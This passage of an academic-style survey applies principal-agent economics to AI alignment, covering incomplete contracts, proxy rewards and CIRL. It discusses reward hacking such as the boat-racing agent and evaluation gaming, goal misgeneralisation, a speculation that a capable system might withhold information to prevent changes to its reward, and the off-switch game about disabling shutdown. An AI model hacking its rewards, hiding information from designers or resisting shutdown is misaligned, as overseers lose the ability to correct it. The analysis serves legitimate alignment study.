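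According to Laffont and Martimort, these losses all involve conflicting objectives and decentralised information, which they call the "two basic ingredients" of incentive theory. They add that hidden knowledge and hidden action would not be an issue if principal and agent had the same objective. In their account, then, an incentive problem requires both conditions. The sale of the invention shows that even both together do not guarantee one.

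Laffont and Martimort say in their book that different objectives and private information do harm only when combined. LaCroix uses only half of this point, that different objectives do no harm without private information, to conclude that principal-agent problems are "fundamentally problems of asymmetric information rather than asymmetric values". To get from their theory to his conclusion, he needs a case in which unequal information does harm even though the objectives are the same.

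### Same objective, different information

If the lawyer is the inventor's business partner and wants exactly what she wants, which is the value of the patent minus the cost of the work, then hard work is worth 70 to him and taking it easy is worth 40. Hidden action does no harm in this case because he works hard whether or not she is watching, and she doesn't need to offer him a bonus.

The number-guessing game is LaCroix's counterexample. If the prize is 100, a blind guess among ten numbers wins the two players only 10 on average.

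The two results are compatible because a different person lacks information in each. The lawyer knows everything he needs, and only the inventor is uninformed. In the guessing game, the person who has to act lacks the information. In these examples, when objectives are the same, the principal's ignorance about the agent does no harm, but the agent's ignorance about the task can ruin the result.

Economists had studied the second kind of case before they had a general theory of incentives. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, started with the team as a particularly simple form of organisation. His later book with Roy Radner, as quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006), defines a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests". The members may know different things and control different decisions. Radner (2018), in a dictionary entry, describes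 two questions for the theory: who should decide and know what, and what each member should do with the information.

Team theory can measure the value of the missing information in the guessing game. Suppose the principal can send one message before the agent guesses. If she can say only whether the number is odd or even, the agent has five numbers left and wins one time in five, so the message doubles their expected prize from 10 to 20. With three possible messages to choose from, the expected prize can reach 30, and each further option can add another 10 until, with ten, they always win.

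If communication is expensive, a blind guess may even be the best policy. Paying 95 to tell the agent the number would leave only 5 of the prize, while a blind guess wins 10 on average. An outsider would see the agent guess wrong nine times in ten, even though both players had made the best decision available to them.

The same trade-off arises in larger organisations. Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, compared communication patterns in a team with many production processes. In one pattern, a resource manager has full information about every process, while each process manager makes local decisions knowing only about his own. Nobody in such a team wants to mislead anyone, so the question is how much information each person should have.

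### How far the dispute is about a word

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, says that a standard team has "no incentive problem since there is no conflict of interest". LaCroix says that a principal-agent problem can arise in this situation. Both would agree that the players in the guessing game win one time in ten and would always win if the agent knew the number. To that extent, they disagree only about what to call a problem. For LaCroix, there is a problem when the agent's action fails to meet the principal's objective, while the economists mean that someone has a reason to act against someone else's interests.

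The economists' usage partly reflects how they divide their subject. For instance, lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) describe contract theory as the study of relationships between people whose personal objectives differ. A team, whose members share an objective, falls outside that field by definition, but it can still fail.

The distinction is still useful because the two failures have different remedies, and a principal who confuses them will spend money on bonuses for people who need instructions. A bonus makes the lawyer work harder, but it would not help the guesser, who already wants to win and only needs to be told the number. Telling the lawyer that the inventor would like him to work hard changes nothing, because he already knows that.

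LaCroix's claim that information is the real cause is more than a matter of wording, but his two examples support it less than they seem to. In the example with different objectives but equal information, he lets the principal write a contract, which removes the loss. In the example with unequal information but shared objectives, he assumes the players cannot communicate what they know. Both losses would disappear if he allowed the remedy in each case, and both would remain if he allowed it in neither. Without a contract, for example, a lawyer who gains nothing from hard work makes little effort even while the inventor watches, and the inventor gets 40 instead of 70.

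He could reply that conveying some knowledge is harder than writing a contract. This may be true, and it fits his wider argument that alignment requires language. But it is a claim about how hard each remedy is in practice, and the guessing game does not support it, because one word would be enough there.

Rauba and colleagues make the opposite mistake. Writing about systems in which a supervising AI hands out parts of a task to other AI agents, they say that unequal information is not a problem in isolation, because agents with fully aligned incentives report truthfully. This is correct only for incentive problems, since a truthful report can still be incomplete. One of their own sources of unequal information is the context window, the limited amount of text that a language model can take in at once. A fully aligned agent that has read a thousand pages still has to leave most of them out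 of its report, and it may leave out the detail that its supervisor needed.

### Making people behave like a team

Assuming a common objective can be a serious mistake. In the 1930s the economist Oskar Lange argued that a socialist economy could work if managers followed rules from a central planning board. In 1967 he said that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second. Laffont and Martimort cite this as evidence that he still saw no problem of incentives. He treated the economy as a team with a common objective and a difficult calculation to do. Soviet leaders hoped at first that a spirit of public service would be enough motivation. They gave this up in the 1930s and introduced bonuses for managers, but among other faults, the bonuses gave managers no proper incentive to keep costs down.

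Groves therefore asked how the head of an organisation could pay people so that they behave as if they were a team. The most familiar method is to pay a wage to those who do the right thing and dismiss those who do not. The head then has to know what everybody did and what they should have done, which is unreasonable to expect in a complex organisation. With profit-sharing, the head needs to know only the total profit, but those who decided badly share in it alongside those who decided well.

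The lawyer's bonus of 25 is a form of profit-sharing, since it is a quarter of what the patent is worth. In Groves's model any positive share would be enough, because the employees care only about their pay and don't mind working hard. The lawyer does mind, and he would not work hard for a share of 20 per cent.

The head of a company with several divisions bases decisions partly on the division managers' reports, and a manager may help his own division by lying. Groves's main result is a set of pay rules under which every manager does best by reporting accurately and deciding well, even though the head knows no more than before. Payments can therefore encourage honest reporting as well as effort. Without payments, a conflict of interest limits how much the informed party can credibly say.

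### Advice from a biased expert

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies such a situation, in which a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call this *cheap talk* because the message costs nothing to send and the receiver cannot check it.

Suppose the traveller now books her own hotel and asks the assistant only for advice. The right price for her is between 0 and 100 dollars a night above the basic rate, with every amount equally likely. The assistant knows the right amount, but it earns a commission and would like her to spend 10 dollars more. For each of them, the loss grows with the square of the distance between the price paid and the price they prefer, so large errors are much worse than small ones.

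Complete honesty cannot last here. If she believed every figure, the assistant would add 10 dollars to the true one. If she expected that and subtracted 10, it would add 20. She could never take an exact figure at face value.

A vague message can still be credible. Suppose the assistant says only "cheap" when the right amount is under 30 dollars and "expensive" when it is over 30. She then spends the midpoint of the range, which is 15 dollars for "cheap" and 65 for "expensive". If the right amount is exactly 30, the assistant would like her to spend 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. It prefers 15 when the right amount is below 30 and 65 when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. Sobel and Crawford showed that the sender in their model always communicates this way, in effect reporting only the range that contains the truth.

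Their model also gives the number of ranges. The right amount lies on a scale from 0 to 1, and the assistant wants *b* more than the traveller does, where *b* is 0.1 in the example. Two neighbouring ranges of widths *u* and *v* meet at the point *a*. The traveller responds to each message with the midpoint of its range, which is *a* − *u*/2 for the lower range and *a* + *v*/2 for the upper one. The point halfway between these responses is *a* + (*v* − *u*)/4. At the boundary the assistant must have no preference between the two messages, so this halfway point must equal the amount it wants, *a* + *b*. Therefore *v* = *u* + 4*b*, which means each range is 4*b* wider than the one below it.

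If there are *N* ranges and the lowest has width *w*, their widths add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and this sum must equal 1. Since *w* has to be greater than zero, *N* distinct messages are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

- With *b* = 0.01, a difference of one dollar, up to seven messages are possible, because 2 × 7 × 6 × 0.01 = 0.84, whereas eight would give 1.12.
- With *b* = 0.1, at most two are possible.
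- With *b* = 0.25 or more, only one is possible, and a message that the assistant sends in every case tells the traveller nothing.

Even a one-dollar difference therefore loses a good deal of information. The narrowest of the seven ranges is about 2 dollars wide, but the widest is about 26, so the assistant can say little that is precise about the most expensive hotels. These numbers apply only when all amounts are equally likely and losses are quadratic. *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* (Dilmé, 2022) gives an approximation for more general cases in which the difference is small.

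The condition gives the largest number of messages that can work, but the parties may use fewer. If the traveller ignores everything the assistant says, the assistant has no reason to choose its words carefully, and she is then right to ignore it. This can happen even with *b* = 0, because two parties with the same objective still have to settle on what their messages mean. The coordination problem of the guessing game can therefore reappear.

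The loss in this model requires both conditions. The assistant's commission would not matter to the traveller if she knew the right amount, and without a commission the assistant could tell her the exact amount and be believed. In the two-message case, her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 18 dollars. The assistant loses too, because her spending misses its preferred amount by about 20 dollars. If the assistant could bind itself to tell the truth, she would make no error and would miss its preferred amount by only 10 dollars. Both would be better off, but the assistant cannot bind itself by promising to be honest, because that promise is also cheap talk.

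Proof would solve this problem. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Suppose the assistant can show the traveller documents that establish the right amount, and she spends nothing extra unless it shows them. It will show them, because it would always rather she spent the right amount than too little. This works even though the assistant's knowledge and commission are unchanged, because she can now check what it says.

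Without proof, she might do better to let the assistant book the hotel itself. It would spend 10 dollars too much every time, which is a smaller error than the 18 dollars she can expect when she decides on its advice. Letting it book remains the better choice until it wants her to overspend by about 29 dollars. Beyond that point, she does best to ignore it and always spend 50 dollars.

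## Objective mismatch: when the agent pursues the wrong thing

The lawyer in the patent example had interests of his own, and the inventor had to pay him to act against them. The designers of an AI system choose its reward themselves. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that designers cannot reward exactly what they want, and so cannot rule out conflict, for much the same reasons that people cannot write a complete contract.

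### A reward function as an incomplete contract

A *complete contract* is an enforceable agreement that specifies what the agent receives for every action in every possible circumstance. Under such a contract, the agent always does best by doing what the principal wants. Real contracts are incomplete, even when they look complete. Suppose a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party means that the farmer must deliver even if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

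A reward function does a similar job, since it assigns a value to every action in every state of the world, and it has similar gaps. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The system learned to score highly by circling around a group of targets, and it never finished the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the reasons economists give for incomplete contracts with the reasons AI reward functions are misspecified. Designers do not think of everything, and because thinking takes time, they eventually stop trying. Just as contracts leave out facts that no court could verify, reward functions leave out things that no known training method can teach. Some gaps are deliberate. People may leave a contract term open so they can renegotiate it when they know more, much as developers plan to revise a reward once they have seen what it produces. Hadfield-Menell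 and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Rewarding only the measurable part of a task can be worse than rewarding none of it. The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed this for people with several tasks. Teachers who are paid by their pupils' test scores will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, if engineers cannot reliably reward a self-driving car for cooperating with other drivers, it may be better to reward speed less.

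People can work under incomplete contracts because they are also bound by terms the contract doesn't state. Suppose a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room, and someone then puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward depends only on the boxes. A human mover with the same contract would walk around the vase, knowing that a court might make her pay for it, that her employer might dismiss her, and that she would feel bad about breaking it. The law supplies many of these unstated terms. Agency law, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes it, covers anyone who acts on another's behalf and subject to their control. A lawyer, for example, owes a client loyalty even if the client never thought to ask for it.

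No simple rule, such as "break nothing", could replace this help. If the boxes contain equipment for treating injured people, the mover should probably let the vase fall, but perhaps not if the patients consider it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to predict, as the mover does, what the community would condemn, and to count that condemnation against an action.

These are two separate abilities, and AI has probably made more progress on the first. A language model trained on a lot of human writing can presumably predict that people would object to a broken vase, but that prediction may not affect what it does. The models that recommended sponsored flights, for example, could probably have predicted that travellers dislike paying double.

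A gap in the robot's reward function is also more dangerous than a gap in the mover's contract, because the mover has other concerns to fall back on when the contract doesn't cover something. The reward function is both the robot's contract and its only concern, so the robot gives no weight to anything the designers leave out.

### The cost of leaving something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out how much harm such an omission can do. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. She cannot list them all, so she gives a robot a proxy that covers only *J* of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute requires less of another. The robot changes the world gradually and raises the proxy as far as resources allow.

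One of their examples is a system that recommends posts to the users of a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but include only the first two in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, the total value to the designers rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

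An example with two attributes shows why. Let *a* be revenue and *b* well-being, with *a* + *b* at most 10, and let the designers' utility be ln *a* + ln *b*. Each extra unit of an attribute then adds less utility than the one before, and utility falls without limit as either attribute approaches zero. The proxy rewards only *a*.

| State | *a* (the proxy) | *b* | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
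| The robot has used all the spare resources | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| The robot has gone on to trade *b* for *a* | 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| The best possible state | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |

At the start, six of the ten units are unused. The robot turns them into revenue, which raises both the proxy and the designers' utility. After that, it can get more revenue only by taking resources from well-being. The proxy rises by another quarter while the utility falls far below its starting value. In the best possible state the proxy is only 5, so the designers could not find that state by looking for a high score.

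The first theorem in the paper is that if the robot's changes eventually settle down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. As long as *b* is above its minimum, the robot can still exchange some of it for more *a*. The designers can still end up better off than they began. If a law kept *b* from falling below 1, for example, the robot would stop at *a* = 9 and *b* = 1, where the utility is 2.20, higher than at the start. The designers would end up worse off only if the minimum were below about 0.42.

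The main theorem gives two conditions under which a fixed proxy is certain to do harm eventually. First, any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of utility *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is *compact*, which means closed and bounded.) Second, at least one attribute that the proxy omits must be able to fall low enough. For any level of utility, however low, the robot will eventually push utility below it if the minimum value of such an attribute is low enough. This holds whichever attributes the proxy covers and however the robot optimises it.

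The first condition fails if one attribute can always make up for another. Suppose the utility were *a* + *b*, with no lower limit on *b*. The robot could then trade *b* for *a* one for one forever, and the utility would stay at 10. The theorem therefore depends on people having needs that cannot replace one another. This seems realistic, since no saving on fares would compensate a traveller who never arrived. It is less clear how often real systems so completely optimise a proxy, or how often a law or a competitor protects what the proxy omits.

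### Remedies for a bad proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two kinds of restriction can make the robot useful again. The first forbids it to change anything the proxy omits. In the example, *b* then stays at 2 and the robot stops at *a* = 8, with a utility of 2.77. Every gain in the proxy is now a real gain, but the restriction is hard to arrange because the robot must avoid affecting things that nobody has listed for it.

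The second remedy is supervision, in which the person inspects the state of the world at regular intervals and can change the proxy or switch the robot off. Supervision alone does not guarantee a benefit, because a wasteful robot could destroy a great deal of *b* for a tiny gain in *a* before the first inspection. If the person has to prepare for the worst case, her best policy is to switch the robot off at once. The paper therefore assumes that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world only a little between inspections.

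Under those assumptions, the person should reward whatever she currently cares about most. The paper measures this by an attribute's *sensitivity*, which is the utility of a small increase divided by the resources it uses. In the example, the sensitivities are 1/*a* and 1/*b*. When *a* is 8 and *b* is 2, they are 0.125 and 0.5, so she should switch the reward to *b*. The robot then moves resources back to *b*, and utility rises to 3.04 at *a* = 7 and *b* = 3. She should stop it at 5 and 5, where the sensitivities are equal and utility is at its maximum. With more attributes, this method can get stuck before the maximum. Combining it with the ban on side effects solves this. The person repeatedly rewards the most and the least sensitive attributes while the robot keeps the others constant.

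Supervision works because the person can see *b* falling and change the proxy. If she could only watch, *b* would still fall to 0.01 and she would lose just as much. Telling the robot how much she values *b* would not help, since its proxy gives *b* no weight. In this model, objective mismatch alone can harm a fully informed principal. This supplies the step missing from LaCroix's argument for condition (a), since a principal who cannot rewrite the objective has no equivalent of the economist's contract.

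### How to measure a mismatch

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats Pan and colleagues' classification of proxy errors into misweighting, ontological and scope errors. A travel assistant would make a misweighting error if it treated a long wait as costing 100 dollars instead of 150. It would make an ontological error if it measured the wrong thing, such as the number of stops instead of the hours of waiting, and a scope error if it considered only the outward journey.

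To decide how much such errors matter, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look at their effect on results. Let *R* be the human's reward function and *π* the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions. The agent is *ε-value aligned* if in every state *s*

*V*\*(*s*) − *V^π*(*s*) ≤ *ε*.

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward, as measured by *R*, that any policy could earn on average from state *s* onwards, and *V^π*(*s*) is what the agent's policy earns, also on average. Alignment is exact if *ε* = 0. The assistant that considers only fares falls 110 dollars short on the flight to Lisbon, so its *ε* must be at least 110. The definition covers every state, so a lucky booking on another day doesn't make the assistant aligned.

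The agent doesn't need the same reward function as the human to be aligned. If an assistant puts the cost of a long wait at 100 dollars and the human puts it at 150, the assistant makes a mistake only when the direct flight costs between 100 and 150 dollars more. If no route has such a price difference, the assistant is exactly aligned.

A shortfall doesn't prove that the objective is wrong, because an assistant with the right objective also falls short if it doesn't know about the traveller's meeting near the smaller airport. The definition therefore measures agency loss from any cause, including ignorance. Brown and colleagues connect the definition to objectives by assuming that the agent is *rational*, meaning that it always takes the best action according to its own reward function. A rational agent is exactly aligned if every policy that is optimal by its own reward function is also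 optimal by the human's.

Other definitions compare the reward functions directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts a proxy as misspecified if it fails to rank results in the same order as the true objective. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead takes the average size of the difference between the proxy and the true reward, over the situations and actions that the agent's policy leads to. The three measures disagree even about the flight to Lisbon:

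| The assistant's objective | Difference in reward for the flight it books | Ranks all flights correctly? | Loss to the traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare and waiting, with 10 dollars added to every fare | 10 | Yes | 0 |
| Fare and waiting, with a long wait costing 100 dollars | 0 | No | 0 |
| Fare only | 150 | No | 110 |

The average difference is misleading in the first two rows because it is larger for the assistant that never makes a mistake than for the one that will sometimes choose the wrong flight on other routes. Ranking is a better test of the objective itself, and the loss to the traveller shows whether the error matters in practice.

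Brown and colleagues also ask how many questions a person needs to tell whether an agent is aligned. In one of their simulated worlds, a robot crosses an island to reach a goal worth 50 points. It loses 1 point for each ordinary square it crosses and 50 for each water square. Two questions are enough: whether the robot prefers going to the goal over crossing more ordinary squares, and whether it prefers ordinary squares over water. In a driving simulation, the best tests classified every agent correctly when a program stood in for the human, and one of these tests needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, the resulting test was 72% accurate.

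These tests assume that the human and the robot describe the world by the same features, and that the robot answers truthfully. An assistant that earns a commission might have a reason to give answers that pass the test. The person could instead watch what the assistant does, but Brown and colleagues show that observing actions can never prove exact alignment, because the agent may act differently the next time it is in that state.

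### Whether a safe proxy exists

If every proxy is imperfect, designers would at least like one that is *unhackable*, meaning that no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Skalse and colleagues about unhackable proxies, and corrects one of them. When the agent can choose from only finitely many policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true objective always exists, apart from some special cases. When the agent can vary its policy continuously, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true objective does, or rank them all equal.

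For example, suppose a traveller values three flights at 2, 1 and 0, and a proxy values them at 1, 0 and 0. If the assistant must choose one flight, the proxy is unhackable because it never ranks a worse flight above a better one. But suppose the assistant can choose at random, with any probabilities. Booking the middle flight for certain has a value of 1 to the traveller and 0 under the proxy. A 10% chance of the best flight and a 90% chance of the worst has an expected value of 0.2 to her and 0.1 under the proxy, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

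Optimising the proxy can still lead to a good result. The policy with the highest proxy reward books the best flight for certain, which is also what the traveller wants. The theorem rules out a proxy that is right about every comparison, but a designer may only need it to be right about the policies the agent is likely to reach.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider very capable agents, which can bring about almost any outcome. They argue that a robot following a random policy would fall over and lie there, useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot pursuing a random objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the values of these two cases.

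Their main theorem shows that a proxy must contain at least *D*/*p* bits of information about the designer's preferences to avoid catastrophe. Here *p* is the average probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, calculated for the most attainable outcome. *D* measures how much better the safe threshold is than what the agent would achieve with a random objective. If the threshold is 0.5 and the random objective achieves 0.01 (after an allowance for its variability), *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes.

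That is less data than many photographs contain, so the theorem is alarming only if the numbers are more extreme. Marklund and colleagues think such numbers are realistic, though nobody has measured them. They suggest that for a coding agent, describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of such outcomes in case most turned out to be unattainable.

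The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A traveller who had rejected a nine-hour wait would have to reject an eight-hour wait separately. A second version allows groups of similar outcomes to have the same value, but the paper argues that this would help little, because similar outcomes are about equally attainable. Flights seem to be a counterexample, because when one sells out, a similar one often has seats. An assistant is therefore much more likely to find *some* acceptable flight than any particular one, which makes *p* much larger and means the proxy needs less information.

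The same paper has a more hopeful result, which it calls *Goldilocks' Law*. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer provides, some proxy optimised to a limited extent does better than the best uninformed policy. The recommendation system that stopped at *a* = 8 had optimised its proxy by about the right amount. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a trained model close to an earlier version or by ending training early. Marklund and colleagues interpret both methods as limits on what the agent learns about its environment. If they are right, giving an agent more information can make a bad objective more dangerous.

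Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's multitask theory to AI. In their model, an agent divides limited effort between several qualities of its work, only some of which the evaluators check. A parameter *λ*, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than what the principal wants, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the result is always worse than the best possible one.

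The outcome may not be much worse than the best possible. Suppose the agent has ten units of effort to divide between two equally important qualities, each worth the square root of the effort spent on it. The best division is 5 and 5, for a total value of 4.47. If the evaluators check only the first quality and *λ* = 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 and 0.5, so it divides its effort 8 and 2, for a total value of 4.24, only 5% less. If the agent cared only about the evaluation, it would spend all its effort on the first quality, and the total value would fall to 3.16.

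Wang and Huang also divide the agent's weight on a quality by the principal's to get an index for predicting which qualities the agent will neglect. They claim that for a quality the evaluators check, an index below 1 means too little effort, but this is not generally true. If the evaluators in the example rewarded the first quality slightly less, at 0.9 instead of 1, its index would be 0.95, but the agent would still spend 7.8 units on it instead of 5. Whether the agent neglects a quality depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities.

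The last main result concerns agents that use tools. Each tool adds something to check, and so does each pair of tools that work together. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 things to check and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluation team that can run five checks per tool would cover up to 50 of the 55, but at most 500 of the 5,050. This calculation assumes that each check covers only one thing. In practice, a single result, such as a traveller arriving in Lisbon on time, can check many pairs of tools at once, so the problem is probably worst in tasks where nobody can easily judge the final result.

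### Goals that nobody wrote

People do not always write the agent's objective by hand. Developers of language models often train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes why this proxy tends to fail under strong optimisation. Early in training, answers with high scores are better. Later, the language model produces answers unlike any that the reward model learned from, and superficial signs of quality determine the score.

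A trained system can also learn an unintended goal even when the feedback in training is correct. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) distinguishes this problem, called *goal misgeneralisation*, from misspecified rewards. The assistant that learned to favour one airline is an example, because "avoid long waits" and "book this airline" earned the same reward in training. Researchers have also produced goal misgeneralisation in experiments.

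LaCroix claims that an artificial agent "has no inherent values" because people program its objectives. The human agents in his 2022 draft, such as a mechanic and an estate agent, bring their own interests to the job. LaCroix is right that an AI system has no interests before someone builds and trains it, but it may afterwards pursue things that nobody programmed. Nobody programmed the preference for the airline, for example, and the traveller can't remove it by correcting the reward function. In that respect, it resembles the mechanic's interest in selling repairs.

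LaCroix might answer that the assistant has acquired only a habit, not a value. The traveller gets the nine-hour wait in both cases, but we could tell them apart by seeing what the assistant does when the habit no longer works. If it merely picks the airline whenever it appears in a list, "habit" seems a fair description. If it also searches other websites for the airline's flights or leaves competitors out of its report, it is pursuing a goal.

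Learned goals strengthen his case for condition (a), because they can produce a mismatch even when the specification is complete. But he has to give up the idea that an AI system's objectives are simply the ones people program into it.

They also make supervision a weaker remedy. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot adopts each new proxy as soon as it receives one. But developers who correct a trained system have to train it again, and it may again learn something they did not intend. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also speculate that a sufficiently capable system might expect its designers to change its reward function and withhold information from them to prevent the change. Its designers would then be like an employer who has to pay a worker to give up an old contract, except that they might not know the system objected to the new one.

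## Informational asymmetry when human and AI share one objective

The robot that knocked over the vase was pursuing a fixed reward that left the vase out. A robot could instead aim to maximise the human's reward, which it would have to learn. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes this as a formal definition of the value alignment problem. It models the problem as an *assistance game*, in which the human and the AI share one reward function but only the human knows what it is.

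### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game has two players, a human and a robot, and the following parts:

- a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each player
- the probability *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ) that state *s*′ follows state *s* when the human does *a*ᴴ and the robot does *a*ᴿ
- a reward function *r*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; *θ*), where the parameter *θ* stands for what the human values
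- a probability distribution *P*₀ over the initial state and *θ*
- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

The game begins with an initial state and *θ* drawn from *P*₀. Only the human sees *θ*, but both players know *P*₀. In each round, the human and the robot see the current state, choose their actions, receive the same reward *r* and see each other's actions. An optimal pair of policies maximizes the expected total reward.

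Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. A robot that simply adopted the function it inferred from watching people drink coffee in the morning would try to get coffee for itself. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the robot's objective is always to get the human what she wants.

The two players receive the same payoff, so their objectives cannot differ. They form a team in the economists' sense, and the game is a pure case of LaCroix's condition (b). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues go further and write that misalignment in AI "arises entirely from the information asymmetry", because people who could characterise the correct reward function could program it into the machine. This is true by construction in the model, but less clearly true of trained systems, since the assistant that learned to favour one airline had a correct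 reward function throughout its training.

The asymmetry gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth *θ* to her and a staple is worth 1 − *θ*. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.51 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot infers that *θ* is above 0.5, probably well above, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her work is worth only 1, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Doing her task slightly worse raises the total value by about 4.

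The robot should therefore interpret an action by considering what the human would have done if her preferences had been different, a point that *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes about assistance games generally. If the human ignores the robot and makes two paperclips, the robot can infer that *θ* is above 0.5. If she makes two paperclips while teaching the robot, it can infer that *θ* is above about 0.55, because below that she would have made one of each.

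To use an optimal pair of policies, the players must have agreed on such conventions in advance. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies players who meet repeatedly and must learn to work together. After each round the assistant sees the human's action and the reward, but not her preference, so it cannot tell what a different response would have earned.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the human has all the relevant information. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call her a "full information agent" and use this property to make the games exponentially easier to solve. Her full information also explains why a robot in such a game would let her switch it off.

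### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that can take an action with utility *U* for the human. The robot can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch, or switch itself off, for a utility of 0. It can also *defer*, which means it announces the action and waits for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

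Suppose that *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that only the human can tell which.

| The robot's choice | Result if *U* = +10 | Result if *U* = −10 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is best because the human stops exactly the actions that would harm her. In general, let *π*(*U*) be the probability that she allows an action of utility *U*. The robot's incentive to defer is

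Δ = E[*π*(*U*)*U*] − max{E[*U*], 0},

the expected utility of deferring minus that of the better alternative. In the example Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. The main theorem is that if the human is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that *U* could have either sign. The robot values the off switch for the information that the human's decision provides. A robot that was certain of *U* would gain nothing from deferring.

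This depends on the human deciding well. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *p*, deferring is worth 6(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 6 − 10*p*, so the robot should defer only if *p* is below 0.4. If it were 95% sure that the action was good, it should defer only if *p* were below 0.05. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the human's error rate has to be lower than the chance that the action is bad. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

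*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes their result as a fine balance, because a robot has less reason to let the human switch it off if it is too sure of what she wants and knows she is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the problem as a game in which an informed player sends a message to an uninformed one.

The number *U* combines what the human values with what the action would do, and the game assumes that she knows both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention in a footnote that the human and robot may have different information about the world, but they discuss only the case where the human knows something the robot does not. An assistant that has read all the code or inspected the machinery will often know things the human does not.

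### An assistant with knowledge of its own

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a human and an AI assistant who may each see only part of a randomly drawn state of the world. The assistant can act, switch itself off, or defer to the human, who then allows the action or stops it. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead.

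In their main example, a human asks an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that is compatible with either the older version ("legacy") or the newer one ("modern"), and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

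| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always defers. The human should refuse on version 1.0, because approval would earn −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, because approval would earn +2 on average. The expected payoff is then (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

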